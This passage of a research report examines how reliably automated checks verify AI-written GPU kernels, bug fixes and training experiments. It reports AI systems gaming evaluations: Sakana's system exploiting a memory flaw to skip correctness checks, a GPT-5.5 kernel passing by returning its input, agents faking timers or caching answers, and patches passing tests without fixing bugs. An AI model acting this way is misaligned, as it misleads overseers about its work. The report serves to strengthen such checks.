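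*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) tests how common such gaps are by breaking correct kernels in thousands of small ways and running the official check on the results. The check missed 16.9% of the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could expose, and the miss rate varied widely between kinds of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Subtracting where the kernel should add | 8.7% |
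| Indexing | Swapping two axes of a matrix | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Choosing the wrong item in a tie | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping the last, partly filled block of data | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Not waiting for parallel work to finish | 27.8% |
| Precision | Keeping a running total in 16-bit numbers | 78.6% |

These percentages don't show how many AI-written kernels are wrong, because fixed rules produced the faults. But according to Du and colleagues, the kinds of faults that most often go undetected are also the ones where real kernel bugs occur.

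A tighter tolerance catches more faults, but it can also reject correct kernels, because rounding error can exceed the limit when a sum contains large positive and negative numbers that nearly cancel. Du and colleagues reimplemented a published test procedure that uses extreme inputs, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Choosing inputs more carefully worked better. With two well-chosen inputs per task, the check caught 94.8% of the faults that weren't used to choose those inputs, compared with 82.9% for five random inputs.

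A kernel must meet some requirements however large the tolerance. For example, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tests whether a kernel gives the same answer every time and whether it passes on the error value "not a number" when the reference does.

A wrong kernel can also pass and appear very fast if the test inputs cover too narrow a range. The operation ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other values unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that the standard tests used only values between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test, and it passed with a speedup of 374. Zhang and colleagues now repeat the test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, which exposes this kernel.

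They kept the shapes fixed because they consider tailoring a kernel to one shape a legitimate way to make it faster. Du and colleagues object that tests with fixed shapes cannot expose many boundary and indexing faults. Which approach is better depends on how the kernel will be used. A company that serves one model with inputs of one shape loses nothing if the kernel fails on other shapes, but a public library needs kernels that work on all of them. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes AI agents that write kernels, applies the stricter standard by rerunning the agents' best kernels on shapes outside the benchmark, including larger ones.

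### Speedups that are not real

The best-documented failure of such a check involved the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for Nvidia chips, which the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented in February 2025. The company announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, but its paper reports a median speedup of only 1.52 times across the 186 tasks that the system improved, so the announced figures came from a few extreme results. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check.

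Sakana AI confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, adding that the system could also exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It promised a revised paper. The fully automatic evaluation had missed the problem, which a person found by reading the code.

A memory flaw in the test can let a kernel pass without computing anything. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes kernels that do nothing and return memory where the reference program has just stored the correct answer. METR removed one suspiciously fast result that seemed to come from this flaw.

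Agents can also cheat the timing. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a newer kernel benchmark whose checks rejected 589 agent submissions, 14.5% of the total. In 134, the agent had replaced timing functions so that they reported false times. Another 100 moved work to a part of the chip's queue that the timer didn't cover, and 67 saved the right answers during the correctness test and returned them during the timed runs. The true share of cheating may be higher, since this counts only what the checks caught. *CANN Bench* (2026) guards against similar tricks on a different family of chips, so the problem isn't specific to Nvidia hardware.

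A checker can reject any reported time that is shorter than the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the relevant number format, so a kernel that does the full multiplication can't finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. This check catches kernels that do nothing, but it misses a slow kernel whose reported time is false but still above the limit.

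Speed measurements can mislead even when nothing is cheating. Some early KernelBench tasks ran so briefly that the fixed time needed to start a kernel could make up most of the measured time. The ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds, so the Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged it until it took about 7 milliseconds.

The choice of PyTorch reference that kernels are timed against matters even more. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices much faster with slightly less precision, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one setting. The original benchmark left it off. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on and added their extra inputs, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. On tasks that combine several operations, nearly all of the drop came from turning on TF32, which made the reference fairer. GPT-5.5 had only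 five independent attempts at each task and no feedback, so 0.88 is weak evidence of what an agent can achieve by testing and revising its kernels for hours.

### Kernels inside a long training run

A kernel that passes tests on its own can still harm the training of a large model. Training runs the same kernels repeatedly, and each step starts from the previous step's results, so small errors in the same direction can build up.

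Such an error can arise when a kernel keeps a running total in the common 16-bit format. Once the total reaches 2,048, adding 1 no longer changes it, because the format has no room for the extra digit. With smaller numbers, the error may stay within the tolerance, and this is the kind of fault that KernelBench's check misses most often. Training also needs kernels that work backward through the network to calculate how to correct it, but neither KernelBench nor METR's study tested those.

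METR notes that in real use, engineers also judge kernels by the whole model's performance and by whether training stays stable. Checking this requires training a model with the new kernel and comparing it with a run that uses the old one, which takes far longer than timing a single operation. It is unclear how often a kernel that passes its own test destabilizes training, and the benchmarks don't measure this because they test only individual kernels or networks.

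### A compiler has to be right about every program

A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip and rewrites the code along the way to make it faster. Changing a compiler is riskier than changing one kernel, because a new rewriting rule can affect every program compiled afterward.

Standard softmax code subtracts the largest input before calculating exponentials, because the exponential of any number above about 89 is too large for the usual 32-bit format. If the inputs to a kernel always lie between 0 and 1, its author can leave out the subtraction and save a little time. A compiler that left it out everywhere would break programs with larger inputs, and tests with inputs between 0 and 1 would miss the error.

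Without a formal proof, developers can only test the new rule on a large collection of programs and hope that the collection represents the rest. Speed is also harder to score, because the rule may make some programs faster and others slower. The overall result then depends on which programs are in the collection and how much each one counts.

One way around this is to check each translation instead of the translator. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, investigate whether language models can replace the part of a compiler that optimizes kernels written in Triton, a language for programming AI chips. A test like KernelBench's could then check each translated kernel separately, and a mistake would affect only that kernel. The drawback is that the search and the test have to be repeated for every kernel.

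The developers of TVM, a machine learning compiler, think agents will still need compilers. They argue that a small, stable compiler gives agents shared tools that they would otherwise have to rebuild each time they work on a kernel (quoted in Barber, 2026, *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*).

### Rating on the six criteria

| Criterion | One kernel | A compiler change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of success | Strong, except on how much precision a kernel may give up | Strong for correctness, weaker for speed |
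| Verification latency | Seconds to minutes | Longer, because many programs have to run |
| Cost per check | Low | Grows with the number of test programs |
| Noise | Low | Low for each program |
| Fidelity | Good for the tested shapes and chip, weaker for long training | Limited by the choice of test programs |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor unless people keep strengthening the check | Poor if the test programs are known in advance |

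Papers disagree about whether a kernel may gain speed by computing at lower precision. Computing in 16-bit numbers and converting the result back was the most common reason for rejection in *SOL-ExecBench*, with 259 cases. *CompoundingKernel* counts lower-precision arithmetic as a fair speedup if the kernel keeps the declared input and output formats and passes the extra tests. Zhang and colleagues built a mild loss of precision into their reference.

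Kernel checks do best on latency and cost. A hundred runs of 15 milliseconds take 1.5 seconds. Compiling the kernel can take much longer, about 200 seconds with the usual PyTorch method, but Du and colleagues cut this to 84 milliseconds with a faster one. In METR's study, running the kernels accounted for 2.5% to 27% of an agent's cost, depending on the model. Noise is also low, since repeated timings in KernelBench varied by less than 3%. But results don't always carry over to other chips. DeepSeek-R1's kernels beat PyTorch on 36% of the multi-operation tasks on one Nvidia chip and on 47% on another.

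Automatic checks are weakest at catching kernels that game them, so people still inspect the code. The Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel, even after it passes every automatic check. Results on an independent benchmark described on Manifund, a project-funding site, are posted only after an audit for cheating, and the benchmark's developer has disqualified several impressive speedups. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) describes a commercial system whose agents rewrite kernels and raise output per chip by a factor of up to 3.7. An engineer has to approve each change before it goes into use, even if it did well in testing.

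## Does passing the tests show that a bug is fixed?

A bug fix can't be checked against the old program, the way a faster kernel can, because the old program is wrong. Someone has to specify what the program should do, usually as a set of tests, and the check is only as reliable as those tests.

### How SWE-bench scores a repair

SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for bug fixing, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. It doesn't see the tests, which Epoch AI describes as two sets:

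- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets. Many of the original 2,294 tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

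A patch can pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, users who switched off automatic evaluation couldn't create the point (1, 2). The program stopped with an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither coordinate was imaginary. With evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part always returned a result that Python treats as true, even when the imaginary part was zero. The developers' fix checks whether the imaginary part is zero. An AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

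*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) looked for more such cases among the passing patches from three AI tools. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to reveal differences between the passing patches and the developers' fixes, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behavior isn't always wrong, so they inspected 77 of those patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that weak tests raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

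### The benchmark in 2026

According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few percent of SWE-bench to scoring close to the maximum in two years. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that demands a detail the issue never mentions. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests cover three, because the developers had fixed all three at once.

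Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is higher partly because it audited only 138 tasks, which its model tended to fail. The 82 flawed tasks it found still make up 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every other task is sound. A model that scores above 84% must therefore be passing some of the flawed tasks, by either guessing the missing detail or remembering it. OpenAI found signs of remembering, as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

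OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too, some because their tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

### What maintainers accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports on a review by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers, who came from three SWE-bench projects, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had once merged, without being told which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their verdicts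 are noisy, and METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After the adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly solve the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. A badly written patch can still fix the bug, so the gap overstates how often broken programs passed the tests. The agents also had only one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and METR expects that better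 prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

Fixes merged by ordinary projects don't always work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for slow code and found that projects merged 41% of those by AI agents and 80% of those by people. The study timed 30 of the merged agent fixes, and 9 brought no significant speedup or made the code slower. For 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the fix had any effect. Maintainers also miss problems. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent changes and found that the odds of one later needing a fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects.

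The coding-agent company Cognition has tried to turn maintainers' standards into an automatic check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers wrote down what would stop them from merging a patch, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code and requires them to fail, which rules out the empty tests found in *Merged, Not Measured*. A model judge grades style and readability. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function, but it sent only the first line of a long warning that way and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so no test of behavior could detect the problem. The patch failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that in a newer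 version, a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

### Bugs that let training continue

In ordinary software, a wrong line of code often produces a visibly wrong result. Training a neural network hides many such mistakes, because the network adapts to whatever the code gives it, and the loss can fall even when part of the code is broken. If held-out text leaks into the training data, the measured loss improves, which looks like progress. A program can also compare arrays of mismatched shapes and report the wrong accuracy for a sound model.

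Masks are another common source of error. When a model learns from conversations, a loss mask selects the tokens (pieces of text) it should learn to produce. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mask for one new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, left out the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop. Amazon uses the paper's system, also called Plumbline, to check training code before teams rely on it. In tests on three training frameworks and five models, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent bugs that let the loss keep falling.

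Another of the 32 involved OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. While loading the model, the code swapped the rows and columns of one weight matrix in each of its 32 "experts", the sub-networks that share the work of a layer. In miniature, the change looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 0), the first matrix gives (1, 3) and the second gives (1, 2). Both are valid calculations, so nothing crashes. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens would have given a lower loss, about 12.2. The loss then fell as training repaired some of the damage.

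| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program run? | Misses the bug | Either matrix can multiply the input |
| Do the matrices have the right shape? | Misses it | A square matrix keeps its shape when its rows and columns swap |
| Does the loss fall steadily? | Misses it | It falls from 17.08 |
| Does the loss start at the right value? | Catches it | 17.08 is far from 1.48 |
| Does one training step match an independent implementation? | Catches it | The gradients differ |

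Gradients are the numbers that tell training how to adjust each weight. Plumbline compares the gradients $g$ from the code under test with $g_{\text{ref}}$, those from the model's original code running on a different type of processor:

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The step fails if $s$ is more than four times the measured noise. The margin is narrow, since $s$ reached 3.44 times the noise in steps with no known defect and was 4.35 times the noise for the smallest defect that failed the check. The comparison also needs a correct original, and one of the five models had no suitable implementation yet.

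Researchers more often use quicker tests. A smoke test checks that one training step runs and gives a finite loss. Overfitting one batch means training on the same few examples until the loss drops, which a working model should manage easily. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 working models. The smoke test caught 3% of the bugs and overfitting one batch caught 24%, while a set of 18 targeted checks caught 78%. One kind of bug made a model ignore its attention mask, which marks the padding it should skip. Both quick tests missed all 27 cases, but a check that shuffled the masks between examples and tested whether the output changed caught 93% of them.

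A tool that tests only the model and one batch of data is better suited to planted bugs than to real ones. Gwardys judged that such tests could catch only six of 27 real silent bugs from two public collections. Most of the others were in the surrounding code, such as the data pipeline, the training loop or the software that splits the work across many chips.

A bug in that surrounding code affected the training of BLOOM-176B, a large open language model. Several chips held copies of the same small layers, and the bug applied a limit on gradients to only one copy, so the copies drifted apart. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss looked normal and the developers didn't notice for 10 days, in a run that used 384 chips. A check that copies of the same weights stay equal would have exposed the bug at once. Jiang and colleagues built a tool that infers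 such checks from training programs that work correctly, and it caught 18 of 20 reproduced silent errors within a single training step. This suggests that silent errors are often quick to check for once somebody knows which two things should match.

### Tracing a crash and reviewing code at Anthropic

When a bug causes a crash, it is clear whether each attempted repair has worked. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging flag triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect.

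The same search would not have worked on BLOOM's drifting weights, because they caused no visible failure that Claude could have seen stop when it changed the right setting. Before anyone knows that something is wrong, the main way to find a bug is to read the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users. That is a substantial share, since those bugs had got past skilled engineers. But the figure leaves out bugs that caused no incident, including any that nobody has noticed. It also comes from a running service and may not apply to training code. The reviewer's usefulness also depends on how many false warnings engineers have to read.

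### Rating on the six criteria

| Criterion | Crashes | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of success | Strong: the program should run | Weak until someone defines the right behavior |
| Verification latency | Seconds to minutes if the crash recurs on demand | One training step with a good reference, otherwise days or longer |
| Cost per check | Low, unless the crash needs many chips | Low with a reference, otherwise up to a full training run |
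| Noise | Low, except for intermittent crashes | None for exact comparisons, high for the loss |
| Fidelity | Good for the crash, weaker for its cause | Good only for the property under test |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak: a patch can suppress the error | Weak wherever nobody has thought to compare |

The rating for silent errors depends mostly on the first criterion. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine categories and finds that eight have no general test of correctness, so each case needs its own. Discovering errors late also takes up a lot of computing time. Wen and colleagues cite a sample of 400 program failures on a Microsoft platform. Failures that appeared only when developers evaluated the model made up 24% of the sample but accounted for 81% of the computing time.

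Passing the tests is better evidence of a fix when the bug is a crash, but a patch can turn a crash into a silent error. The SymPy patch did this by removing the check that produced the error message.

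## When does a small training run settle a question about settings or architecture?

Once training code runs correctly, researchers use it to compare settings, such as how large a correction training makes at each step, and architectures, which are the designs of the network itself. They judge both by training a model and measuring its loss on held-out data, so a program can do the scoring. Training a large model for every candidate would cost far too much, so they train small ones and hope that the best candidate will also be best at full size.

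### Searching for settings

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before training, unlike the parameters, which the model learns. Examples are the learning rate (the size of each correction), the batch size and the number of layers. Hyperparameter search means training a model with one combination of settings, recording its loss on validation data (text held out for such comparisons), and using the results so far to pick the next combination.

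The simplest method picks combinations of settings at random. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries combinations that the model predicts will do well. Neither method requires any knowledge of neural networks, because both work only with lists of numbers and one score for each list. People could therefore automate this work long before language models could write code. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) traces random search and several forms of Bayesian optimization to papers from 2011 and 2012.

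They also tested whether language models do the job better. They took Karpathy's five-minute training loop, extracted 14 hyperparameters from its code, and ran each of nine methods three times, for 24 hours on one chip each time. Every search started from a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte.

| Method | Best loss found, average of three searches |
|---|---|
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization | 0.9768 |
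| CMA-ES, which shifts its guesses toward settings that did well | 0.9785 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing values for the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code freely | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code freely | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES, with Opus 4.6 allowed to overrule it on 30% of trials | 0.9739 |

A language model that could only choose values did worse than random search, because it settled on a narrow range early and stayed there. Two other methods built on language models had the full record of earlier failures but kept proposing networks too big for the chip's memory. Oversized networks made up 48% and 61% of their trials, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE. The hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model did best, probably because CMA-ES tracks the results while the language model adds knowledge of how this type of network usually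 trains.

Ferreira and colleagues ran three searches with each method, too few to show whether Opus 4.6 is better or worse than TPE when it edits code freely. The gap is 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical spread between repeated searches with the same method, so the results don't support their conclusion that Opus 4.6 still falls short. The hybrid's lead of 0.0029 over TPE is larger than the spread and easier to believe.

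### How many runs does a comparison need?

Two runs of the same training recipe end at slightly different losses. Much of the difference comes from the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe and $d$ the true difference between two recipes. If a researcher trains each recipe $n$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The usual test reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

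$$d = 2.8\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

With $s = 0.003$ and $d = 0.002$, this gives 36 runs of each recipe. At five minutes a run, the 72 runs needed to test one small change take six hours on one chip, and a change half as large would take four times as long. Large effects need far fewer runs to confirm. In the Mac mini experiment, halving the depth changed the loss by about nine times $s$, so one run of each recipe was enough.

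Automated loops make the problem worse because they test so many changes. If an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect, with one run each, the best will look about $2.5s$ better than the average by chance. With $s = 0.003$ that is 0.0075, nearly four times the real improvement in the example above. If one of the 100 changes lowers the loss by 0.002 and the other 99 do nothing, the real improvement will have the lowest measured loss only about 4% of the time.

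Rerunning the leading candidates with new seeds fixes this, because good luck in the first run doesn't carry over to the second. Prime Intellect, an AI company, used this kind of rule in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), a study of agents trying to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent has to train its recipe eight times on seeds it can't change, and the average loss must be below 3.27859. A recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 would meet that threshold by luck about once in a thousand tries, which implies an $s$ of about 0.0013.

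The rule rejects a recipe with a true average of 3.2786 half the time, even though that is a real improvement on 3.28. It also gives less protection if an agent keeps submitting claims, because 100 worthless claims would have roughly a 10% chance of producing a false record. Prime Intellect fixed the number of samples at eight partly because models in earlier experiments had exploited their freedom to choose it.

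Comparing two recipes on the same seed can save many runs, because the seed's effect on the loss cancels to the extent that both recipes share it. If the two losses have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.75 would cut 36 runs to 9. Prime Intellect deliberately left this out of the agents' instructions. In 42 runs the agents discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss far less than changing the seed, and several then redesigned their tests around this.

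### What automated loops have found

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) gives more detail on Karpathy's two-day run, whose 20 improvements carried over to a larger model. The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and on one with 24 the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round brought it down to 1.65 hours, as Karpathy wrote in a comment on Hacker News.

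The result on the larger model is good evidence that the changes were not all luck, because that model was a fresh test. But the 20 changes were tested together, so a few could be useless or slightly harmful without anyone noticing. The larger model is also still very small, since it trains in under two hours.

The project that inspired the second round, modded-nanogpt, is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the training time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn, mostly through a long series of human contributions.

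Prime Intellect used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes, which emphasizes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. It ran 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 chips for up to eight days without internet access. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600.

| Model | Best record, in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
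|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

The ranking comes from a noisy selection of runs. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps, so Opus 5's lead of 10 steps over Kimi K3 means little. Fable 5's lead of 194 steps is more convincing, although its best run lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. Fable 5 was still ahead when both had the same time, number of experiments or amount of output.

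Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of ideas after one unlucky seed or treated their own coding errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique, row normalization, because it had scaled the numbers wrongly. The stronger models tried borderline changes on three seeds before running eight. They also revisited old results, because a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting after the rest of the recipe had changed, and Kimi K3 removed two parts of its previous record recipe that no longer helped.

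None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect didn't test the winning recipes on larger models and is not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would scale. Other groups, including Recursive and Intology, have also run automated research on the nanoGPT contest. Prime Intellect cites a less favorable result from Intology. Its agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips and recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

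### Architecture needs the result to hold at full size

A researcher can choose a new learning rate for each model size, but a laboratory has to choose an architecture before an expensive training run begins and can't easily change it partway through. An architecture that performs best among small models is useful only if it performs at least as well as the alternatives at the size the laboratory will train.

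Early attempts to automate this work treated it much like hyperparameter search. In neural architecture search, people list possible parts and connections, and a program searches for the combination with the best validation score. As *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out, the list is fixed in advance, so the program can't find designs outside it. Language models don't have this limit because they can write new code, but they may still only adjust numbers instead of exploring new designs.

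So far they seem to do a little of the first and much of the second. In Karpathy's second round, the agent added two architecture changes that helped, one of them an extra connection that skips layers, after Karpathy had told it to look to modded-nanogpt for inspiration. Ning and colleagues' agents also recombined known techniques. In one case, they found that the software for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to each other, was slowing training down. With a fixed time budget, removing such a delay can improve the score as much as a better design would.

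### Which advantages last as models grow

Even a change of setting can lose its advantage as models grow. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how often to repeat a small collection of text during training. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model of 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139 nats (the usual unit of loss), far more than the typical variation between random seeds.

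Learning rates are easier, because the best value tends to follow a rule. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, found in small experiments that the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters $N$, those that the model uses for each token:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-1/2}$$

Their smallest model has 0.88 billion such parameters and used a learning rate of 0.0008. The largest has 23.6 billion, about 27 times as many, so the rule suggests dividing the learning rate by 5.2, which gives 0.00015. They used 0.00014, which worked, but only more runs at that size could show whether another value would have been better.

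The researchers had weaker evidence for their choice of batch size. In small models of three widths, halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. Validation loss fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% at two of the widths and rose by 0.1% at the third. Halving the batch for the largest model was still a reasonable bet, but the small runs hadn't settled whether it would help.

A new optimizer's advantage can shrink as models grow. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the long-standing default. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuned each one carefully, and found none more than 1.4 times as fast. The best alternatives, including Muon, which is part of the nanoGPT contest's recipe, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but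 only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

Much of the exaggeration came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. A researcher who tuned a new optimizer but left AdamW at its usual setting could therefore report a twofold speedup for a method that was no better. Stopping early can also mislead, because training recipes usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during that phase.

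The result of a careful comparison can still depend on conditions that seem incidental. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon, while Wen, Hall and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. The benchmarking study did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most about 100,000 tokens, while theirs had at least 400,000, and the two AdamW variants are good at averaging out the noise of small batches. The benchmarking study also tuned mostly on models of 124 and 210 million parameters and reused many of the settings for larger ones.

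Some advantages grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute several historical improvements each save. If an old method needs compute $C$ to reach a given loss and a new one needs only $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. For most changes, though, such as newer activation functions or ways of encoding word order, $f$ was below 2 and hardly depended on $C$.

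The big exception was the change from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. A researcher who ranked ideas by their benefit in tiny models would have seen that the Transformer was better but badly underestimated its advantage.

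The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so any claim about large models is extrapolation. The study's result on combining changes depends less on model size. Multiplying the changes' separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7, but together they achieved only 7.9. A loop that tests each change alone will also overestimate the combined gain, which is a good reason to retest old changes after adding new ones, as the stronger agents in Prime Intellect's contest did.

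### Can small models predict large ones?

Researchers often train models of several sizes and fit a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to the amount of computing $C$:

$$L(C) = \epsilon + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and $k$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Fitting a curve to each of two architectures shows which has the lower loss at a given size and whether the curves are likely to cross.

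Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models below about 100 million parameters can yield reliable scaling laws if they are tuned enough, although many researchers distrust laws from models this small. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, choosing the best of a varying number of random settings at each size. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible. A law appeared with 64, and with 256 it predicted the loss of larger models well.

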